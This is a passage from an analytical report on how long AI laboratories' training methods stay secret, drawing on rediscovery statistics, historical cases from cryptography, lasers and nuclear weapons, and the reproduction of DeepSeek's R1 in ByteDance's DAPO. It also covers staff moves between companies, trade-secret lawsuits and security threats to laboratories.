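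Z.ai credited all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to more post-training. In the model card, it calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities and was surprised by its skill at exploiting them.

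Z.ai could not buy answers from Mythos Preview, but by the summer it could have bought them from other strong American models. Interconnects doubts that training on such answers (distillation) was the main cause. A company can't copy practice tasks, or the software that runs thousands of them at once, from a rival's answers, but it may be able to buy them. Interconnects reports that American data companies have been selling training environments to Chinese developers, possibly including many that American laboratories also use. A laboratory whose staff keep its method secret can still have part of it spread through a shared supplier. Interconnects is unsure how large this trade is.

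### Secrets that nobody has heard of

These four cases are well known because a developer announced an impressive result and somebody then came close to it. Many useful methods come with no such announcement. A laboratory that found a way to filter its training data that made every run 30% cheaper would have no reason to tell anyone, and outsiders would see only that its models were slightly better than expected. If no rival found the method for five years, it would still be missing from the table because outsiders wouldn't know it existed. A list of famous cases therefore probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

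Outsiders also struggle to tell whether followers found the same methods or different ones that worked as well. They can compare AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold because both teams published. The evidence for o1 is Chen's remark, which covers only "some" of the ideas. There is almost no evidence about GPT-4's methods, and Claude 3 Opus could have reached the same scores with rather different ones. In such a case, the method lag may continue after the capability lag has ended.

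None of the cases can be compared with an otherwise identical one in which the developer published at once, so none directly shows how long secrecy delayed others. The closest comparison is between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI published much of the method for GPT-3, and researchers elsewhere waited 23 months for the weights of a roughly equal model. They waited 16 months for a rough equal of GPT-4, whose method OpenAI withheld. Secrecy can't have shortened the wait, but Meta and others wanted a model like GPT-4 much more than anyone had wanted a copy of GPT-3, and they were ready to pay for it.

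## How soon does someone else find the same method?

A laboratory can vet its staff, restrict access to its code and hide its models' reasoning, but it can't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently. Secrecy therefore can't delay a rival for longer than that discovery would take.

### How often people make the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such discoveries "multiples". In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics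 in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples: many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

Sceptics object that many of these discoveries were not really the same. Two people can reach an idea by different routes and describe it in different words, and social scientists have argued for decades about when two discoveries count as the same, as INSEAD Knowledge notes. This matters for training methods because two algorithms can share a principle but differ in the details that make one of them work at scale.

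The lists also leave out failed attempts, and historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem without solving it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged that discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions".

Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, reviews more systematic counts in *How common is independent discovery?* He reports that a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies about a 2.5% chance that somebody else will finish a given project first. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found that 2.9% involved more than one independent team. If a discoverer abandoned an idea and the chance that somebody else would publish it stayed at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody would do so within 20 years would be 54–67%, so an ordinary finding could stay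 secret for decades.

More researchers pursue important findings. The most popular group of proteins in that field drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that no one else makes a finding within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy expects the longest waits for ideas that look important only in hindsight. In AI, one example would be a training method whose benefits appear only at large scale. Every frontier laboratory already wants a way to make models reason better, so the importance of such a method would be clear from the start.

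### Public-key encryption

Cryptography is a good test of these ideas because governments kept the methods secret, and researchers inside and outside government left dated papers. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces had trouble supplying those keys. Public-key encryption removes that need because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

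James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had no reason to look for a way to communicate securely without a shared secret because he assumed it was impossible. Then he found a 1944 Bell Telephone report that proposed having the listener add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. In January 1970 he proved that something similar could work for written messages, as he recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods. American academics later made the same discoveries and published them.

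The table also includes differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers that a team at the computer company IBM kept secret.

| Method | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA encryption | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
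| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, 1990 | About 16 years |

Cocks's method and RSA are very similar, although discoveries called "the same" often differ. In both, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number N and makes N public. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to some power and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Reversing this is easy for someone who knows the two primes and very hard for anyone else. Cocks always used N itself as the power, while RSA lets the recipient choose it. Ellis called the differences superficial.

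GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible to Cocks's method for doing it. Researchers publishing openly took only ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the idea to RSA. One likely reason is that anyone who read the paper could work on the problem, while GCHQ had only its own mathematicians.

Ellis also misjudged how close the academics were. In July 1976 he wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme practical. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) history, they had a working method a month later. By October an NSA memo had concluded that the secret was out, although GCHQ admitted nothing until 1997. An AI laboratory could similarly misjudge its lead, even if it reads everything its rivals publish.

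GCHQ gained little from being first. It decided that Cocks's method was too expensive to use at the time, as Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports.

### Why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer

IBM's team found differential cryptanalysis while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, who had been on the team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that explaining those reasons would have revealed this technique, a powerful attack on many other ciphers, and weakened America's advantage over other countries.

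The attacker encrypts two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. DES combines each with the same secret key bits, k. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the key drops out of the comparison. DES next passes the result through fixed lookup tables, which turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. In one example, 8 of 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, where an even spread would give two. An attacker who follows the likeliest differences through all 16 rounds of DES can work out bits of the key.

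Outsiders showed no sign of knowing the method for at least 14 years. Then three sets of researchers found all or part of it within about two years. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break a small version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the attack. Sean Murphy published it in 1990.

The wait was long partly because few people were looking. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) credits the publication of DES with helping to create a community of public cryptographers, which then needed years to develop. Public-key encryption also solved a problem that anyone planning a large computer network could see, while researchers had no comparable reason to suspect that a general method for attacking ciphers existed.

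IBM had also used its secret to strengthen DES. The attack needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break the full cipher, so researchers studying DES had little reason to think the attack was worth pursuing. FEAL was much weaker, and Biham and Shamir (1993) say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that it prompted the first version of their attack. With only one case, nobody can say which of these causes mattered most.

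Outsiders can also find something that the holders of a secret have missed. In the 1990s Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which breaks the DES cipher with about a sixteenth as many messages as differential cryptanalysis needs. Landau thinks the attack was probably new even to the cipher's designers.

All these dates concern the public literature. Another country's intelligence service could have found the same methods earlier and said nothing.

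### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that n laboratories are looking for a method that another laboratory has kept secret. Each has a constant chance of finding it, at a rate of r times a year, so each would need 1/r years on average. Because any of them could be first, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first rediscovery is

1/(nr).

If each laboratory would take three years on average to find the method, its rate of discovery, r, is one third per year. With five laboratories working independently, the first rediscovery comes after 0.6 years on average, or about seven months. With n laboratories, the chance that none has found the method after t years is e^(−nrt).

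| Laboratories searching | Average wait for the first rediscovery | Chance that nobody finds it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 72% |
| 2 | 18 months | 51% |
| 5 | 7 months | 19% |
| 10 | 4 months | 4% |

Any particular laboratory still takes three years on average. If the five learned nothing from one another, the last would need almost seven years. How long secrecy works therefore depends on who it is meant to delay. A laboratory that wants to be the only one with a method can expect that to last seven months. If it is worried about one careless competitor, it might have three years, unless the competitor gets the method another way.

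Announcing a result raises r. If an announcement tripled each laboratory's rate, the seven months would shrink to a little over two. AI systems that do research could raise r too.

The seven months are close to Cottier's best guess that other developers would have matched GPT-3 six months later without OpenAI's papers. This agreement means little because the three-year figure is only an illustration and nobody has measured r for a real training method. Even a known rediscovery date is weak evidence of the average wait. Under this model, the gap of three years and four months between Cocks and RSA is compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average wait of about one to 65 years.

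The assumption of a constant rate of rediscovery is also doubtful. The rate for differential cryptanalysis seems to have stayed close to zero for a decade, then jumped once there were more cryptographers and an easier target. The rate for an AI method could jump similarly when the chips needed to test it become cheap enough.

Methods also differ in difficulty. Suppose that each laboratory needs one year to find an easy method and five years to find a hard one, and that half of all methods are easy. The average wait until one of five laboratories finds the method is still seven months, but it is about ten weeks for an easy method and a year for a hard one. A company that doesn't know which kind it has can't rely on the average.

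### Searching in the same direction or in different ones

The model also assumes that the laboratories search independently. If all five instead read the same papers and try the same ideas in the same order, they count as one laboratory. The first rediscovery then takes three years on average, and all five make it at about the same time.

Now suppose that the five laboratories pursue different lines of research, and only one line leads to the secret method. The average wait is again three years, because only one laboratory has a chance of finding it. Rediscovery comes soonest when several rivals work on the right problem in different ways.

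Groups of researchers that stop communicating tend to work on increasingly different topics. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' papers diverged a little more in topic each year, according to research that Clancy describes. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on a kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

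AI laboratories are much less isolated than that. They still share a large published literature, and researchers often move between them. But if they keep publishing less, their research may diverge, and each secret could last longer than it would if only one company were secretive.

### Separate discoveries at AI laboratories

Clear cases of rediscovery are rare in AI. The best evidence is Mark Chen's remark that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepMind's early work on larger language models hardly counts as rediscovery, because making models larger was not a secret idea.

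Moonshot released its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1. Both companies compared each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts, and neither used tree search or a separate model to score each step. Neither could have copied these choices from the other's new paper. But both had seen OpenAI's announcement, and DeepSeek had published its method of comparing attempts in early 2024, so Moonshot could have learned that method from the earlier paper.

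There is less evidence from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly developed similar hacking skills separately in GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but neither company has published enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether they used the same method.

GCHQ could support its claim with dated internal papers that the academics could not have seen. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the two sides had invented the method in parallel. An AI company could keep similar records of its experiments, but it would have to release them to convince anyone. Even then, an employee hired from a rival might have brought a useful hint that nobody recorded.

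Companies also have little reason to reveal that a rival has found their secret. According to Biham and Shamir, IBM's team kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for 18 years, until after others had published the technique. Chen's remark also came after DeepSeek's paper. If two laboratories find the same method and neither publishes, each may believe it is the only one, and outsiders will not know about the rediscovery. The known cases are therefore probably an undercount.

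## Why is a published paper often not enough to copy a method?

A team that reads about a new training method still has to make it work, which can take weeks or months. Some of the details it needs are missing because the paper's authors withheld them, and others because the authors never wrote them down or didn't realise they mattered.

### Knowledge that stays with people

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." The distinction matters for secrecy because developers can choose whether to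 publish what they simply haven't written down, but no paper could give away knowledge that nobody can put into words.

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how the technique for building a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, reached Britain. A Canadian defence laboratory built the laser in early 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Harry Collins, a sociologist, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Several had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that did succeed had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved somebody going to work elsewhere for a long period.

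The laser was not large, and its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But small differences could stop it from working. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of the capacitor, a heavy electrical part that had to be very close to the top electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold it there, but someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the connecting wire too long for the laser to work.

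The people who had built a laser didn't always know which details mattered either. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and couldn't. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

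A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Rivalry made learning harder, because some hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the crucial detail.

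Collins acknowledged that he had picked a field that suited his argument because it was new and experimental. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a more extreme case, in which Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. The Russians' technique included hanging the crystal from a greased silk thread in a way too subtle to describe.

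### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same effect in nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. The Soviet project most resembles a rival working from a very complete paper. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, which MacKenzie and Spinardi say was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

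Britain took five years to build an atomic bomb, even though it had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the British team could list the bomb's components but often didn't know how to make them. For example, nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve.

These dates overstate the effect of tacit knowledge because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and nobody can say how long the design work would have taken if they had been given some. It is similarly hard to tell how much of an AI developer's delay comes from lacking chips and how much from lacking training methods. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them made the step faster than the Americans had, which is evidence against a large effect of tacit knowledge.

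Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the best test of whether a country can make up for a lack of know-how by buying equipment. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs from abroad, but by 1991 it had neither a working bomb nor a settled design. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the programme's likely source of plutonium.

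Much of the difficulty in these cases came from physical materials. A training method is mostly software, which can be copied perfectly, so a rival with a laboratory's complete code would avoid most of the problems that the laser builders had. The comparison works better for a rival with only a paper, and it works best for very large training runs, which cost too much to repeat many times and depend on thousands of chips that keep breaking.

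### What Meta wrote down while copying GPT-3

Meta released its notes and daily logbook from training OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, "so other researchers can more easily build on our work" (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). The logbook is 114 pages long, and most of what it covers would never appear in an ordinary paper.

The training ran on 992 chips from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Hardware failures forced the engineers to stop and restart it by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it also restarted automatically more than 70 times. The engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. *OPT-175B*, a technical profile of the model, calculates that the run made progress only 52% to 59% of the time, so about a month of computing took two months.

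The model also became unstable, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, sometimes rose sharply and did not recover. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. Choosing which copy took some judgement, because they had to check other measurements for signs that the trouble had already begun. They also tried a different training algorithm partway through, but switched back when the model soon stopped improving. Before the main run, they dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because those parts made a much smaller model unstable.

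Meta may have caused some of this trouble itself. The GPT-3 paper gives a peak learning rate of 0.00006 for the largest model, and Meta's paper gives twice that for OPT-175B. Even so, the GPT-3 paper has no instructions for what to do when the loss shoots up.

The logbook shows that people can write down much of what they learn during a training run. Other teams have since published similar advice:

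- Google's PaLM had about 20 sudden rises in loss, and its engineers recovered by returning to an earlier copy and skipping some of the training text, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts.
- The team behind K2, an open model with 65 billion weights, kept four spare servers ready beside the 60 in use and saved 360 copies of the model along the way. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week.
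- Meta's Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

Llama 3's training was interrupted nearly nine times a day on average. Per chip, that is about a third of OPT-175B's restart rate, although the two teams may have counted differently. A new team can now read how several others dealt with such problems, so this part of copying a method is easier than it was in 2021. The leading laboratories have since trained much larger models but have published little about the problems they met.

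### ByteDance's first attempt at R1's method

DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, almost a year before its paper on R1 itself. After the R1 paper came out, a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, applied the algorithm to Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from the same experiment. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's first run reached only 30%. The team then added five changes, one at a time.

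| Training run | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run on the same starting model | 47% |
| ByteDance's run with the basic algorithm | 30% |
| Also ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| Also letting unlikely words become likelier faster | 38% |
| Also penalising very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Also giving every word equal weight | 42% |
| Also skipping problems the model always or never solves | 50% |

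The last change is the easiest to follow from the mathematics. The algorithm scores each of the model's 16 answers to a problem +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, then compares it with the group:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If four of the 16 answers are right, m is −0.5 and s is about 0.87. Each right answer gets A ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.6, so the training makes the right answers likelier and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every score equals the average and A is zero for all of them. The model learns nothing from that problem. As it improves, more and more problems become useless in this way. The ByteDance team threw them out and drew new ones until every problem in the batch had both right and wrong answers.

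The change involving unlikely words loosened a safeguard in the algorithm that normally stops a single update from raising a word's probability by more than 20%. A word with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while a word already at 90% is hardly restrained. Under this limit, the model soon gave nearly identical answers and stopped exploring. The team raised the limit on increases to 28% and left the limit on decreases unchanged.

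Two of the other changes dealt with the length of answers. One changed how the team scored answers that ran out of space, which it had been treating as failures even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The other made words in long answers count as much as words in short ones.

The gains in the table depend on the order in which the team added the changes, so skipping useless problems might have added more or less than eight points if the team had done it first. The team averaged 32 attempts at the whole test to reduce the effect of luck, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one percentage point is still only about a third of a problem.

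Yu and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek's paper "may have" left out critical details, and noted that other groups had also struggled to reproduce its results. Their inference is plausible, but they did not show that DeepSeek used these five changes. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used twice ByteDance's learning rate and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, while ByteDance allowed at most 20,480. Some of the 17-point shortfall may therefore have come from ByteDance's own choices, especially the part due to answers being cut off.

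The delay was short either way. The ByteDance team published its paper on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and had by then beaten DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. It also released its code, settings and 17,000 practice problems, so the next team could start from a score of 50% instead of 30%. A university group, with fewer chips and engineers than ByteDance, might have needed much longer to find the same fixes.

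### How often people and AI agents reproduce papers

Edward Raff, a computer scientist, reported in 2019 that he had tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5% of them. When he wrote to authors with questions, he reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors replied, but only 4% of those whose authors didn't. This resembles what Collins found among the laser builders, although authors who reply may also write sounder papers. Most of the methods Raff tested could run on modest hardware, so his success rate is weak evidence about large models.

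AI agents can now do much of this work. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Princeton University, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data, using 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025, after the researchers corrected mistakes in the grading, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

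OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. It uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and graders check 8,316 requirements. The best agent then tested scored 21%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Those scores are now out of date. If the length of software task that agents can complete has doubled every four months, it has grown about 30-fold since then.

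Even a perfect score on these tests would not mean that an agent could copy a frontier laboratory's method from a paper. CORE-Bench supplies the original code. PaperBench supplies notes that clarify the papers, so the agent doesn't have to work out the missing details itself. Neither test includes a training run lasting months on thousands of chips.

### What withholding only the details can achieve

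AI coding agents are probably lowering this barrier. They help most with methods that take little compute to test. Each of ByteDance's five changes takes little code, and the hard part was finding out which changes to make. An agent that can start training runs, read the results and try again could do much of that searching, though it would still need chips for every attempt. Agents help less with problems that appear only in very large runs, because neither they nor people can find those problems by experimenting on small models.

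Suppose a follower needs six months to discover the basic idea of a method and then three months to work out the details. With a complete paper, it would need one month to get the method working. If the leader publishes nothing, the follower takes nine months instead of one, so secrecy delays it by eight months. If the leader reveals the idea but withholds the details, the follower takes three months, so the delay is two months.

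Now suppose agents make the work on details three times as fast, with or without the paper, but don't help the follower find the idea. Withholding the details then gains the leader only 20 days instead of two months, while complete secrecy still gains it more than six and a half months. Agents would therefore weaken partial secrecy much more than complete secrecy, unless they also became good at finding ideas.

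Even with a complete paper, the follower needs a month to copy the method, which is a point in favour of publishing. Not everyone can use a method on the day the paper appears, and the groups with the least experience are likely to wait longest. A laboratory that wants outside researchers to check its safety claims could describe its general approach and results but withhold the settings and code. It would lose some of its lead, but less than if it published the full description.

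The benefit of withholding details also depends on the method. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published settings saved little compute for anyone copying the model. Details seem to matter more in reinforcement learning, where a handful of changes raised ByteDance's score from 30% to 50%. But a laboratory may not know which of its details matter, just as the laser builders did not. And an engineer who joins a rival can still use the details that were never written down.

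## How much leaks through staff, and can laboratories prevent it?

Manufacturers rarely keep a technical secret for long. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data he had collected from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

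Such information travels through staff who change jobs, conversations at conferences, shared suppliers, patents, and products that competitors take apart. The averages don't show how much each channel contributed. After learning how a product works, a competitor still has to copy it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and colleagues found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years.

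A company that rents access to a closed AI model can't take it apart the way a manufacturer can take apart a rival's machine. People are therefore probably a more important channel for training methods than they were for most of Mansfield's firms.

### Staff moves between laboratories

In July 2025 Meta began hiring for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself, OODA Loop reported. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match the offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

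Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026) lists 46 moves by researchers between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to September 2026, 19 of them to Meta. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left for OpenAI. Another researcher worked at Meta, OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind within about fifteen months. Software compiled the list from press reports, so it may contain errors, and it omits moves the press didn't report.

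Broader data suggest that Anthropic has gained the most from these moves. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to the Zeki data in Fortune (2026). DeepMind's figure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

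Retention is a better guide to leaks than the ratio of hires to departures, because a fast-growing company can have a high ratio and still lose many people who know its methods. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that n people know a method, that each has an 80% chance of staying for two years, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of them has left after t years is

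0.8^(nt/2).

| People who know the method | Chance that none leaves within six months | Chance that none leaves within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 57% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.4% |

At OpenAI's retention rate, the chance that none of 20 people leaves within six months falls from 33% to 14%. Some people who leave don't spread the method, because they join universities, found companies in other fields or keep their promises of confidentiality. But many who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A laboratory that needs 50 people to run a method should expect at least one person who knows it to be working for a rival within a year.

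Most of these moves are between American companies. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there, probably in part because the pay is better. Staff moves therefore probably help American laboratories keep up with one another more than they help Chinese laboratories catch up. This would fit the short lags among the American leaders.

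### What researchers tell one another

Staff can pass on secrets without changing jobs. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) found that in at least one industry, steel minimills, engineers at competing firms routinely gave one another proprietary know-how. They met at conferences and elsewhere, learned who was knowledgeable, and formed what von Hippel calls an informal trading network. An engineer who helped a competitor with a problem could hope for help in return.

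AI researchers also gossip. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. Most contacts share only what their employers would approve of, but others have occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information.

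Yet one of the biggest secrets of recent years seems not to have spread through gossip. By November 2023, OpenAI had the project that became o1, but it did not release the model until September 2024, and people were leaving the company throughout those ten months. Buck heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies knew about the approach. His account is second-hand, but it fits the fact that competitors released their own reasoning models only in the months after OpenAI's announcement.

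DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, but according to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so staff may have carried the rule from one company to the other, but each company may also have worked it out separately.

### What the law can stop

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California law makes almost all such clauses void, so an engineer can leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic, also in San Francisco, the following Monday.

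English courts enforce non-compete clauses that they consider reasonable, which gives DeepMind, based in London, an option that its American rivals lack. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-compete clauses lasting six months to a year, and that the company kept paying them during that time. Researchers will still remember the methods after a year, but the methods may be out of date. If methods improve threefold a year, a researcher who has waited a year arrives with techniques that need about three times as much compute as the newest ones. A rare breakthrough would keep more of its value. The clauses also don't restrict DeepMind's employees in California.

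In California, a laboratory must rely mainly on trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also prove that somebody acquired it by improper means (Bloomberg Law, *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, 2026). Working out a method from a product or public information is legal, and so is independent rediscovery.

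In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint said that Li had sold about $7 million of company stock, quit three days later, and then admitted the theft in writing. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The lawsuit and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

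The second lawsuit, from September 2025, accused OpenAI of poaching xAI's staff and encouraging them to steal trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI amended its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed it again without allowing another amendment. She found that asking recruits about earlier projects is a routine part of hiring. If it counted as misconduct, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

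Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. If the case had gone further, use would have been one of the hardest things to prove, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A finished model may show no sign of how it was made, so most of the evidence would be inside OpenAI.

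The law therefore works better against employees who copy files than against those who share what they remember, because downloads leave records. An engineer can tell new colleagues, without leaving a record, that a promising approach failed at large scale, which may save them months of work.

A lawsuit can still discourage other people from leaking. A study of the semiconductor industry, described by SSTI, found that a firm's reputation for suing could stop former employees from using its knowledge elsewhere. The effect was strongest when the new employer was too small to pay for a legal fight, which is true of a start-up but not of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

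### What stronger security would demand

A laboratory can also try to prevent leaks. For the RAND report on protecting AI methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an outsider might obtain a method and asked 20 experts how feasible each was for attackers with different resources. The experts thought that even the weakest attacker, a lone amateur with several days and $1,000, could feasibly trick employees into giving access (social engineering) or draw on the knowledge of former employees. They ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, as the most serious category of threat.

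One way staff leak methods is through elicitation, in which somebody steers a friendly conversation towards what they want to know. A researcher at a conference dinner may answer a technical question without realising that the answer is secret. Former employees also may not know which parts of their expertise belong to their old employer.

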